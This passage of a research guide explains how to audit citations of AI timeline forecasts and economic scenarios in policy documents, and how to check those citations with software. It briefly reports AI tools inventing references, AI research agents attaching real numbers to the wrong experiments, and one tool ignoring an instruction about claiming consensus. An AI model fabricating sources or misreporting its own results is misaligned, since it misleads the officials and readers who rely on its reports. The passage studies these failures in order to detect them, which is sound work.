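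The version of the model behind the famous story was also out of date within nine months. The team updated it on 8 June 2025, before titotal published the critique, and titotal linked to an archived copy of the method because more changes were coming. In their response, the forecasters announced a restructured model with longer timelines than the original. Sarma and colleagues cite a December 2025 update to the AI Futures Model.

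### "Experts predict superintelligence in 2027"

A policy document might well summarise all this as "experts predict superintelligence in 2027". The seven tests still apply, except that the auditor checks which point on the probability distribution the date represents instead of checking its unit, because a date has no unit as money does.

| Test | In the claim | In the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Superintelligence | The model's event is a superhuman coder, which comes earlier in the story |
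| Point on the distribution | Not given | The story is near the most likely date, and the authors' medians are later |
| Date | 2027 | For the coder alone, a median of August 2027, corrected to November 2029 |
| Scenario | Not given | One storyline, supported by two forecasting methods |
| Range | None | A 55% chance of the coder by the end of 2027, corrected to 30% |
| Condition | None | The date depends on how likely growth is to accelerate |
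| Credit | "Experts" | A small team of forecasters |

The verdict is "contradicted", because AI 2027's first footnote gives a later median than the claim does. The verdict holds even if naming the most likely date counts as a kind of prediction, because most readers of "experts predict" will assume that the experts think the event will probably happen by then, and these experts thought it would probably happen later. The claim is also a poor summary of expert opinion in general, since the 2023 survey's combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

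A more careful sentence would have passed the audit in April 2025 but would fail today because of the correction: "One forecasting model gives a better than even chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027." An accurate sentence about the story needs no update: "In 2025, a team of forecasters published a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027, though they thought a later date more likely."

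### METR's simpler model

On 10 February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR described an eight-parameter model based on the AI Futures team's larger one. According to METR's *Notes*, the model predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

Eight parameters are few enough for an outsider to test. Raising and lowering each one separately takes 16 runs and shows which assumptions the date depends on. A larger model may represent the world better, but readers will have more trouble finding out why it gives a particular answer, and even the AI 2027 developers missed the bug in their own model.

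A document that rounds the 99% up to "full automation" describes a very different situation. If AI did 99% of the work instantly and people still did the last 1% at their old speed, research would go at most 100 times faster. At 90% the limit would be ten times, and at 100% this limit would disappear.

A citation that says "METR predicts" would also need a qualification, because METR publishes its *Notes* separately from its main research and labels them "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation". A fair citation would credit Kwa's model and mention that it appeared in a research note.

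The 2032 date does not contradict the corrected AI 2027 model, because an AI could be superhuman at coding several years before it can do nearly all of a researcher's work. Most of the apparent disagreement between forecasts shrinks when the event stands next to the date:

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, the story | Superintelligence | Around the end of 2027 |
| AI 2027's model, corrected | Superhuman coder inside one company | Median November 2029 |
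| METR's simpler model | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI, by the website's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines better and cheaper at every job | 2116 |

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because several independent methods show it. But an auditor should check how independent any two sources are. AI 2027's first method extends METR's measurements, and METR's simpler model is based on the AI Futures team's work. A document that cites both as separate evidence partly counts the same evidence twice.

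### The Chambers of Commerce's 10%

Economic scenarios need the same audit as dates for superintelligence, even though they look more solid. In the British Chambers of Commerce's modelling from November 2026, the two results for UK GDP, about 2% and over 10%, are both roughly 1.45 times the product of the productivity gain and the share of tasks affected. This factor looked like a standard adjustment for extra investment.

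Anthropic, which researched the two scenarios for the Chambers, had published a model of the American economy two months earlier. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use exactly the same inputs for two of their three scenarios:

| | Lower scenario | Higher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% |
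| Simple product | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| Extra US GDP at the start of 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| Extra UK GDP at the end of 2031 | About 2% | Over 10% |
| US result divided by the product | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| UK result divided by the product | About 1.43 | At least 1.46 |

The American model does include an investment step, but not as a fixed multiplier. For the higher scenario, it works roughly as follows:

1. AI can affect 30% of tasks, and people use it for 40% of the work in those tasks, so AI is involved in 12% of all tasks.
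2. A 57% productivity gain is 0.45 in natural logarithms, which economists use because they make percentage changes easier to add. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.45 gives 0.054.
3. Tasks done by people account for 60% of the economy's costs, so overall productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.054, or about 3%.
4. Automation moves work from people to computers and other capital, which raises the return on capital. Investors respond, and the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI.

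Capital earns between 40 and 44% of income in this scenario, so 13.8% more capital adds about 5.4 percentage points to GDP. Productivity adds about three points and higher unemployment subtracts about half a point, which compounds to a total GDP gain of 8.3%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from extra capital rather than directly from higher productivity.

How much capital arrives is an assumption. In the model, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the gross return on it. Korinek and colleagues chose the 3 themselves, as half of an estimate from earlier research, and then varied it:

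| Growth in capital per 1% rise in its return | Extra US GDP | Change in the average wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | −1.6% |
| 3%, the published case | 8.3% | +2.1% |
| 6% | 9.1% | +3.7% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | +5.6% |

GDP rises in every row, but the average wage falls in the first. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the model's public web page, reports that average wages rise across the three scenarios. This is correct for the published cases, but a document that cites it should add that the result depends on investors supplying enough capital. The GDP result depends much less on that assumption.

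The Chambers' model plausibly has a similar investment step, but the matching ratios don't prove it. "Around 2%" could mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5%, so the true ratio in the lower scenario could be between 1.1 and 1.8. Several other methods would also fit the Chambers' wording. Multiplying the simple products by 1.5 gives 2.1% and 10.3%. In the standard textbook model, once investment has fully caught up, output rises by the productivity gain divided by labour's share of income. Dividing the products by a labour share of 0.6 gives 2.3% and 11.4%. The later date may matter too, since investors have almost two more years to respond by the end of 2031. ABC Money gives the Chambers' inputs and results but not the equations that connect them, so the auditor should record the investment step as likely and ask the Chambers to confirm it.

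The scenario names are a bigger problem for anyone citing the result. ABC Money describes the 10% as the effect of "high AI adoption", and the Chambers' director general, Shevaun Haviland, attributed it to "going full throttle". In Anthropic's paper, the same inputs belong to the middle scenario, "substantial change". In the "extreme change" scenario, AI does 30% of tasks and US GDP is 32% higher. A reader who takes 10% as the upper limit has been misled by the label. An official has even less basis for using it as the expected result, because Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them".

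The claim that AI "could lift UK GDP by more than 10%" is supported but missing a qualification, because it omits the lower scenario, which gives about 2%. An auditor who searches for the number may also find the wrong source, because the book of essays that accompanied the modelling cites a PwC estimate, unrelated to the Chambers' work, that GDP could be up to 10.3% higher in 2030.

Anthropic's web page has a similar problem with its survey of the American public. It reports that the typical respondent's answers imply GDP 10% higher by 2030, but the median in the paper is 8.6%. Respondents gave neither number. The researchers asked them what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how long displaced workers will need to find jobs, then put each person's answers into the model. They could do this only for the 3,259 of 10,980 respondents who answered every question. The survey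 therefore supports the claim that Americans' answers imply a gain of 8.6% in Anthropic's model, but not the claim that Americans expect AI to raise GDP by 10%.

### What can a document cite from a scenario without a probability?

Governments also write scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* updates a set that officials developed in 2023 and published in April 2025. Departments have used the earlier set to stress-test policies. A document that calls it "the government's 2025 scenarios" gives the right publication year but makes the thinking seem two years newer than it was. The office notes that AI capabilities have advanced dramatically since 2023.

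Suppose officials test a retraining programme against five scenarios and find that it copes with demand in four. The policy document can report that result, but not as an 80% chance of success, because the authors chose the scenarios to differ from each other, not to be equally likely. Adding two scenarios with slow progress might change the result to six out of seven without any change in the programme or the world.

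A document can also properly cite a scenario's assumptions, what follows if they hold, and officials' judgment that the possibility was worth preparing for. It should not describe the middle scenario as the expected one unless the authors do. The International Energy Agency calls its Base Case for data centres a central projection, so a government can cite it as one. But in the OECD's scenarios for AI and productivity, "medium" only means between slow and rapid.

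Sarma and colleagues think planners should treat AGI forecasts in general this way. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A probability alone often doesn't help them choose a policy, because they can know that an event has a 20% chance without knowing whether a particular policy would make it less likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts instead, such as how a timeline would change under a different level of investment.

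This approach works well for deciding which plans to write, but less well for deciding how much to spend on them. A finance ministry can't fully fund its response to every plausible future, so it will weigh them by likelihood even if nobody writes the weights down. Stating those weights as somebody's judgement is better than letting readers infer them from how vivid a story is. AI 2027 compares its scenario to a war game about Taiwan, which nobody would cite as a forecast of invasion. But because it was also accompanied by published probabilities, an auditor should treat the story as a scenario and the model as a forecast, and check which one a document cites.

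### An extended audit record

The record used for the £400 billion needs seven more entries for a scenario forecast: version and date, scenario name, definition of the event, percentile, key parameter, result when it is varied, and later revisions. Here are three of the cases above:

| Entry | AI 2027's model | Anthropic's model | Chambers' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Original, April 2025 | Working paper, September 2026 | Published 4 November 2026 |
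| Scenario name | First method, with Lifland's parameters | Substantial change, second of three | Higher of two |
| Definition of the event | A company develops AI that does any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply | US GDP at the start of 2030, compared with the same economy without AI | UK GDP at the end of 2031, compared with what it would otherwise be |
| Percentile | Median, August 2027 | None, no probabilities attached | None reported |
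| Key parameter | How much AI speeds up AI research | Response of capital to its return | Tasks done with AI and the gain on each |
| Result when it is varied | Correcting the formula adds 9 months | 6.4 to 10.0%, instead of 8.3% | About 2% in the lower scenario |
| Later revisions | Median moved to November 2029, then a new model | Version 1.0 of the web tool, with more planned | None reported |

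The definition should say who has to observe the event. A company might keep a superhuman coder secret for months, in which case outsiders could not score the forecast on time. For an economic result, the definition should also state the baseline. "GDP 8.3% higher" means higher than GDP would have been without AI, which nobody will ever observe. A reader could easily take it to mean higher than today.

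The auditor should choose as the key parameter the one that changes the cited result most and that informed people disagree about. The choice can depend on the claim being audited. In Anthropic's model, the supply of capital affects only the size of the GDP gain, but it affects whether the average wage rises or falls. If the source does not vary the parameter, the auditor can do so when the code is public, but should label the result as the auditor's own.

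When a forecast has been revised, the auditor needs the dates of both the revision and the policy document. An official who cited the model's August 2027 date in May 2025 quoted it correctly, but one who cited it in 2026 had missed a correction that the forecasters had published, which makes the failing more serious.

### Does the record flatter weak models?

A form with entries for percentiles and parameters can make a rough guess look rigorous. titotal objected to AI 2027's model partly for this reason. titotal argued that people in physics want a model to have strong theoretical support or a good match with existing data before they base decisions on it, and that this model had neither. titotal refused to offer an alternative model, arguing that precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans that can work despite extreme uncertainty.

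The forecasters replied that people can't avoid acting on some view of the future. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is implicitly betting on how soon AI will change the profession, even if they refuse to give a number. The forecasters also pointed out that "extreme uncertainty" could mean spreading the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years or giving some weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies, and that these two readings lead to very different plans.

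Both sides could accept the record as a description of what a source contains, because checking whether a source supports a claim doesn't endorse the source. The record's last two entries also tend to reveal a model's weaknesses. "August 2027" seems precise on its own, but much less precise next to "moved by 27 months after corrections". The forecasters mention an error in another influential model, and correcting it would move the median for transformative AI the other way, from about 2040 to about 2030. Because corrections can move forecasts this far in either direction, a document that needs a single figure should cite a period such as "around 2030" and leave out the month.

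The objection is stronger when a model's structure is wrong, because changing one parameter at a time won't reveal the error. A model that allows only steady growth could give almost the same date in all 16 runs of an eight-parameter test and still miss an acceleration. Anthropic's reviewers raised this kind of problem when they argued that its model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In that model, research does not improve AI's own abilities, so no value of the capital parameter would show the effect.

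An auditor can reduce this problem by adding two lines, one on whether the model was tested against past data and one on what critics say it leaves out. For AI 2027's original model, the first line would read "not before publication". If most of the other entries read "not reported", the auditor should recommend removing the number from the policy document, since a more precise citation would make it look better founded than it is.

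## How often do citations fail, and can software find the failures?

Famous mistakes, such as the IPCC's date for the Himalayan glaciers, are poor evidence of how often citations fail, because people look hardest at prominent claims. To estimate the rate, auditors have to sample citations before knowing which ones are wrong, then check every citation in the sample. Medical researchers have done this since the 1980s.

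### One in six in medical journals

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combines 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations. It estimates that 16.9% of citations misrepresent the source in some way and that 8.0% do so seriously. Researchers in this field call these misrepresentations quotation errors, whether or not the citing text uses quotation marks. Misspelt names and wrong page numbers don't count.

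In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all. One early study found authors who wrote that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mention the syndrome. A minor error does not change the main point, as when a paper says "42 patients" but its source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count secondary citations, in which an author cites a review article instead of the research it describes.

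Studies differ so much that a new one could plausibly find a total error rate from 5% to 46%. The average rate has not improved in 40 years, and it is only slightly lower in prestigious journals.

The two meta-analyses measure different quantities, so comparing their rates doesn't show that citations have become more accurate. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a higher error rate of 25.4%, with 11.9% major errors. Most of the difference comes from whether researchers divide the errors by the number of references or the number of citations. Authors cite the same reference 1.56 times on average, so if a study finds 25 errors in 100 references cited 156 times, the rate is 25% per reference but 16% per citation. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the 28 studies from 2015, the old 25.4% became 17.0%. Mogull had already made a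 similar correction in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017) and arrived at 14.5%.

If 8% of citations contain a major error and errors occur independently, a document with 20 citations has an 81% chance of containing at least one. Finding a major error in a long AI strategy is therefore not unusual. The error may still matter, since in an earlier study Baethge rated 21% of wrong citations as highly important to the paper's message and only 5% as negligible.

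### Policy documents seem to do worse

In *The accuracy and accessibility of cited evidence*, Hui, Sheridan Rains and colleagues (2019) adapted the medical method to ten British policy documents on mental health. They compared 236 statements with their references and found major errors in 19.1% and minor ones in 21.2%. In most of the major errors, the source did not support the statement. For example, a guide for nurses described a systematic review of trials on exercise and depression but cited an article about a register of people who had lost weight.

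Another document said that 70% of people in drug treatment and 86% of people in alcohol treatment had mental health problems, but the source gives 75% and 85%. Hui and colleagues' note on this error swaps the two alcohol figures, so audits also need to be checked.

The reviewers also recorded whether a reader could reach the evidence. About 15% of the references led to a document that only cited the evidence, and another 8% led to a dead end, such as a leaflet that repeats the claim without giving a source. They could not find 5% of the sources.

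The true rate for policy documents could be higher or lower. Hui and colleagues chose statements by hand, not at random, and used only those with a single reference. They also excluded documents with fewer than ten references to scientific articles, and many documents had no references.

The only other close comparison covers a single, already notorious report, the White House's 2025 *Make America Healthy Again* (MAHA) report on children's health. In *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)*, Marcus, Monaghan and colleagues checked the report's 154 citations to peer-reviewed studies. Two people rated each citation, and if they still disagreed after discussing it, they chose the milder rating.

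| Documents | Citations checked | Accurate | Minor error or partly accurate | Major error or inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical texts, 46 studies | 32,074 | 83.1% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| British mental health policy | 236 | 59.7% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| MAHA report | 154 | 48.7% | 31.2% | 20.1% |
| Legal briefs by American psychologists | Not given | 72.8% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

(The medical row doesn't add up to 100% because not every study reported every kind of error, and some counted secondary citations separately.)

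Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for AI policy. *Frontier Lag* measured how outdated the AI models in research papers are, which is a different problem. Judging by the other fields, an auditor might expect between one in 12 and one in five citations to fail seriously. The rate for AI strategies could fall outside that range because they rely heavily on forecasts, which have more conditions that a citation can leave out than a count of patients does.

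Careful review can probably bring the rate down. The Dutch audit of the IPCC found no significant error in 32 summary statements. At an average serious-error rate of 19.1%, the chance of finding no serious errors in 32 statements would be only about one in 900. The comparison slightly favors the IPCC, because the Dutch analysts often classed weak support as a comment instead of an error.

### Sources that do not exist

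On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy. Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* reports that at least six of its 67 references were fictitious. Editors of several of the cited journals had confirmed to News24 that they never published the articles. Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, withdrew the draft on 26 April. According to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), the department's "most plausible explanation" was that the citations were AI-generated.

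Even this count changed as people repeated it. Six fake references out of 67 is 9.0%, but DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) gives the share as at least 10% of the references to academic sources. Both figures can be right if no more than 60 of the 67 references were academic. But *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes all 67 as academic. If so, "at least 10%" would require a seventh fake.

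ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had a similar problem with a report from autumn 2025. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, 26 of the report's 492 footnotes (5.3%) were incorrect. osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports* describes the faults as broken links. Links often break because organisations move their web pages, but one dead link to a Microsoft page had probably never worked. Its address contained "APT29", a common name for a Russian hacker group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. ENISA admitted using AI, but only for "minor editorial revisions".

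Private consultants have made the same mistake. Newser's *Australia Paid Deloitte $290K for a Report. There's an AI Issue* describes up to 20 errors in a report for the Australian government, including made-up quotations from a judge. The academic who found them became suspicious when he saw a law professor credited with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

These percentages come from documents that became known for their fake references, so they aren't base rates. Even so, they are lower than the share of citations in the British policy documents that seriously misrepresented a real source. An audit that looks only for fakes will miss most of the serious errors. The first version of the MAHA report cited studies that did not exist, and the government deleted all but one of them in a revision. But many of the faults that Marcus and colleagues found were in citations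 to real research. For example, the report cited a study to argue that a food safety system makes life difficult for small producers, without mentioning that the study was about the Romanian meat industry.

Invented references also seem to be getting rarer, at least from AI tools that search before they answer. George cites studies in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations, GPT-4 18% and GPT-4o about a fifth, but all three models are now old. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools on 102 articles about a weather pattern. Five tools, running on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, searched for the articles, and three tools wrote literature reviews. Every article they named was real. A sixth tool's search results included one invented article, with a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers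 give an article) that belonged to an unrelated paper. The researchers did not score that search because it had used their own dataset.

### Four checks for software

Checking a citation involves four questions, and each is harder to automate than the one before:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does the quoted passage or number appear in it?
3. Does the passage support the sentence?
4. Does the number belong to the row, column and year that the sentence describes?

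The Guardian used software to help check whether the references in submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries exist. According to Al-Shorouk, an Egyptian newspaper, a program extracted the references and compared them with academic databases, and reporters then checked by hand the submissions with a high share of unmatched references. They found at least 39 submissions with references that appear to be invented. AInauten's *‘Scary’: how misinformation and AI hallucinations are infiltrating Australia’s parliament* adds that committees have already cited some submissions whose sources seem to be mostly fake.

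The real number is probably higher than 39, since a submission with one fake among 30 genuine references would not have stood out. More than 100 submissions also contained links with a marker that ChatGPT adds. The marker shows that somebody used ChatGPT, but the link may still lead to a good source.

The hand check was essential, because a program can fail to find a source that exists. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' test, Claude Code, an AI agent that can use a browser, found 15 of the 102 articles without a library login and 79 with one. Without the login, it found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society, whose website had blocked it. Sources cited in AI policy documents can be harder to find, because governments mostly cite other official reports, which academic databases often leave out.

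A program can also report that a source exists when it does not. One Australian submission credited an invented paper to Divna Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Queensland. When she looked into it, one of Google's AI services summarised the paper as if it were real. An auditor should therefore look for the publisher's page and check that the title, authors and DOI all belong to the same work.

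Once the auditor has the file, software can reliably check whether a quotation appears in it. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM for a supporting quotation and page number from each article, then searched the files for the quotations with an ordinary script. All 100 quotations from Codex and all 101 from Claude Code appeared word for word. NotebookLM altered seven of its 101, and more than half of the rest were not on the page it gave.

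The third question was much harder. Of the 102 articles, 18 discussed the weather pattern in depth and 84 mentioned it only in passing. All three tools recognised the 18, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Such a tool could easily accept an accurately quoted report as a source for a forecast that the report mentions only once.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

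The best evidence on the fourth question comes from research papers written by AI agents. In *Into the Unknown*, a test of AI research, nine agents each wrote 15 papers. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 on research integrity, which could suggest widespread fabrication. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used the agents' saved files to find out where the unsupported numbers came from.

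They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. The labeller saw the sentence or table cell containing each number and the three closest matches in the agent's files. A number was "traceable" if the files gave the same value for the same experiment, measure and model, "wrong source" if the value appeared only for a different experiment, measure or model, and "not found" if it did not appear as a result. Of the 211 numbers left after excluding 45 that were settings rather than results, 158 were traceable, 47 were from the wrong source and six were not found.

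Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values in the wrong place. The share falls to 81% after weighting, which corrects for how the researchers chose their sample. The other six weren't necessarily invented, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it.

Two members of the research team did the labelling. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled, which gives a kappa of 0.89. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.) The 0.89 slightly overstates their agreement, because the first person had revised four labels that broke the written rules. Before the revision, kappa was 0.75. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so 47 is, if anything, too low.

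The mistakes closely resemble those that people make with AI forecasts:

| What went wrong | In an AI agent's paper | In a claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A standard deviation presented as an error rate | A median of 5% called a mean |
| Wrong group | The baseline method's score given to the new method | All data centres' electricity use credited to AI data centres |
| Wrong total or average | One run's result presented as the average of three | An annual sum presented as a ten-year total |
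| Wrong condition | A result from a different arm of the experiment | A figure for 2030 given as 2035 |

The shares may not hold for newer agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents did not pass it on any paper.

### How a program checks where a number belongs

A simple search for the number is almost useless here, because a misplaced number is in the files by definition. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares words. It finds every entry that rounds to the number in the paper, then scores how well the entry's label matches the text around the number:

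score = shared words / (√(different words in both combined) × √(words in the claim))

Suppose the claim has four meaningful words, the label has five, and they share three. Together they contain six different words, so the score is 3 / (√6 × √4), or 0.61. If they share only one word, they contain eight different words and the score drops to 0.18. The program requires a score of at least 0.12.

The program then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If any of them scores as well as the original number, the match could be a coincidence, and the program does not certify it. In one paper, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program correctly did not certify it.

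Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the human labellers had seen. The table compares the methods on all 211 numbers:

| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 |
| Program that compares labels | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 95% | 19 of 53 |

All 19 of the unsupported numbers that Claude accepted were real values from the wrong place. The two methods work better together. Of the 129 numbers not used to tune any method, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those were traceable.

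The program's rejections are much less reliable than its certifications. People judged 57% of the uncertified numbers traceable in one sample and 72% in another. If a document had 100 numbers and the program performed as it did on the agents' papers, it would certify about 23, of which perhaps two would be wrong. A person would then check the other 77 and find 44 to 55 of them traceable. Publishing all 77 as errors would therefore be a serious mistake.

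The program would need changes before it could check an AI strategy. It ignores whole numbers without a percent sign, because in scientific papers these are mostly counts and years, so it would skip £400 billion and £140 billion. It also reads data files with clear labels, but a government's source is often a PDF with the scenario name in a heading several pages before the number.

An AI checker's results also depend on the model used. The official judge in *Into the Unknown* was GPT-6 Astra. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, twice as many as the official judge. The two setups also differed in other ways, and nobody has established which verdicts are closer to an expert's. An audit that uses AI should therefore name the model and keep its answers.

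### Where research agents introduce errors

Officials increasingly have AI tools that search the web and write a report with citations. Usually, one agent summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator combines the notes into the report. Errors can enter at every step, as they can in a chain of citations.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each agent's sentences with the material that the agent had received, so that it would not get the blame for another agent's mistake. An AI model sorted the mistakes into four types:

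- Hallucination: the agent's material does not support the sentence.
- Reliance on uncited material: the sentence matches the material, but that part of the material had no citation.
- No citation: the material had a citation, and the agent dropped it.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the citations that the sentence needs, but not all.

The study covered three open-source systems. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of those errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. So if a reader follows a citation and finds nothing relevant, the statement may still be true but cited to the wrong source.

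Agents that summarised one document at a time did best, with mistakes in 1 to 15% of sentences. When AI-Q's search agent summarised several documents together, it made mistakes in 62% of sentences. The systems ran partly on small or older models, including GPT-5 mini, so current rates are probably lower, but summarising several documents together may well still be the weak point.

The AI model's labels matched those of human reviewers in 76% of cases, which is good enough to show a developer where to look but not to decide whether a particular citation supports its claim. The researchers also told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it the original passages instead of another agent's notes. With these changes, the share of claims with proper support rose by about five percentage points. An official who uses such a tool can similarly open the original source for every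 number instead of relying on the tool's summary.

### What a person still has to judge

Software has trouble detecting when a citation drops a condition, because a sentence can leave one out and still follow from its source. For example, a program that checks only whether the source supports a claim would pass the UK government's "up to £140 billion", which omits the much lower figure for the slow scenario.

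Choosing the wrong scenario causes a similar problem. If a strategy states that AI is expected to add £117 billion in 2030, a program can find the source and match the number to a table row labelled "medium". But the table doesn't show whether "medium" means "expected", so an auditor has to read how the modellers chose their scenarios.

Sometimes an omission matters only because of another passage in the same document. The MAHA report stated that ear tubes did not reduce children's ear infections in trials, but left out that the cited trial had compared the tubes with antibiotics. Marcus and colleagues might have accepted this omission if the report had not also argued against antibiotics. A program that checks one citation at a time will never notice the problem, because doing so requires connecting two claims with different sources.

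Auditors could instruct an AI model to look for all these things, and newer models may do it well, but nobody seems to have measured how often current ones detect that a policy document has left out a condition stated in its source. Instructions alone may not be enough. Al Kalbani and colleagues instructed their tools not to describe anything as a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, but one tool's output still included the phrase "absolute consensus".

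Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard because they sometimes disagree. Kappa between reviewers averaged 0.73 in the seven medical studies that reported it and was 0.69 for the MAHA report. Reviewers may also agree less about minor errors than about major ones, so software often leaves people the cases they disagree on. When a policy depends on a claim, two people should judge the citation separately and record any disagreement.

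Software can make checking citations much faster if the auditor asks it for a table instead of an essay. Each row should contain the claim, the exact sentence from the source, its page number, the row and column headings if the number comes from a table in the source, and every condition the source attaches to the number. A script can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, leaving the auditor to decide whether the policy document dropped a condition its readers needed.

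## What happens after an error is found?

An auditor who finds an error should first write to whoever published the number. Fixing the mistake may only require editing a web page, and a regulator will want to know whether anyone has raised it with the publisher. If that fails, Britain and the United States both have formal ways to request a correction. These can get officials to respond, but none lets an outsider force a government to withdraw a forecast.

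### Routes in the UK

Anyone can complain to the UK's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation. Its legal remit is official statistics, which excludes most AI forecasts. But under *Our Interventions Policy*, it may also intervene "on an advisory basis" over forecasts, modelled numbers and research that the government has commissioned. The government's £55 to £140 billion estimate would probably qualify, as would a minister's use of Google's £400 billion figure.

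The regulator objects when someone uses statistics to make "a descriptive statement that the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support", even if the statement is accurate. "Up to £140 billion" might be such a statement, because the estimate in the slow scenario is £55 billion.

The Office for Statistics Regulation can write letters and publish statements, but it can't order a correction, and most of its interventions are private. It investigated 219 cases in 2024/25 and cut its response time to 13 days, from 27 two years earlier. In 2022, the immigration minister told Parliament that one in five Albanian men arriving as migrants claimed to be under 18. Research Live's *Concerns raised over transparency of Home Office statistics* reports that the charity Full Fact complained because the Home Office had published no data to check this figure against. The regulator then wrote to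 a senior Home Office official, asking that ministers rely on published statistics where possible.

Only members of Parliament can ask parliamentary questions, so an auditor has to persuade one to help. Ministers can reply without providing what was asked for. Ben Spencer got an answer to his question about the £400 billion in 17 days, but it didn't include the underlying calculation. The Ministerial Code expects ministers to correct mistakes they make in Parliament at the earliest opportunity. That rule doesn't apply to Rachel Reeves's mistake about the year for the £140 billion, because she made it at a summit, but an MP could still ask her department about it.

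The Aqua Book, the government's guidance on quality-assuring models, is meant to catch errors before publication. The Treasury issued it in 2015, after modelling mistakes led the government to cancel the award of a major rail franchise. It separates the roles of commissioning, carrying out and checking an analysis, and calls for more checking when more depends on the result. An outsider can't enforce the guidance, but can ask who checked a model and what they found. This wouldn't help with the £400 billion figure, because Public First produced it for Google.

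### Requests for correction in the US

The Information Quality Act lets people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. *Information Quality Act of 2000*, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, describes a request for correction followed by a request for reconsideration. Agencies set the details. The Department of War, for example, accepts requests only from people the information affects, aims to respond within 60 working days, and allows 30 more for an appeal.

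In a 2019 memo, OMB complained that agencies often took a year or more to respond to correction requests, and told them to take no longer than 120 days unless the requester agrees. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *White House Moves to Strengthen Information Quality Act*, agencies should also answer each argument, show OMB their draft response and give appeals to different staff. The institute, a free-market think tank, then filed two requests of its own, with the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA. Its *CEI Letter to OMB*, a petition for stronger enforcement, reported that neither agency had replied.

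An agency that ignores a request risks little. The Department of Justice, for example, says its guidance on information quality is not legally enforceable and creates no rights. The Act also covers only what agencies publish, so it is easier to use against a government report than against an official's social media post.

### The "gold standard science" order

On 23 May 2025, President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* tied this process to a much broader set of rules. It tells agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings, document uncertainty, state the material assumptions behind a model's results, and be open about how likely a scenario is, all of which an auditor of AI forecasts would want.

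The order lists agencies' use of RCP8.5, the disputed high-emissions climate scenario, as one example of bad practice. It calls RCP8.5 a worst case that requires implausible amounts of coal, as climate researchers had already argued. But Ellickson (2025), who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *Fool's Gold* that the order starts from a dubious premise and lacks the citations scientists would normally give.

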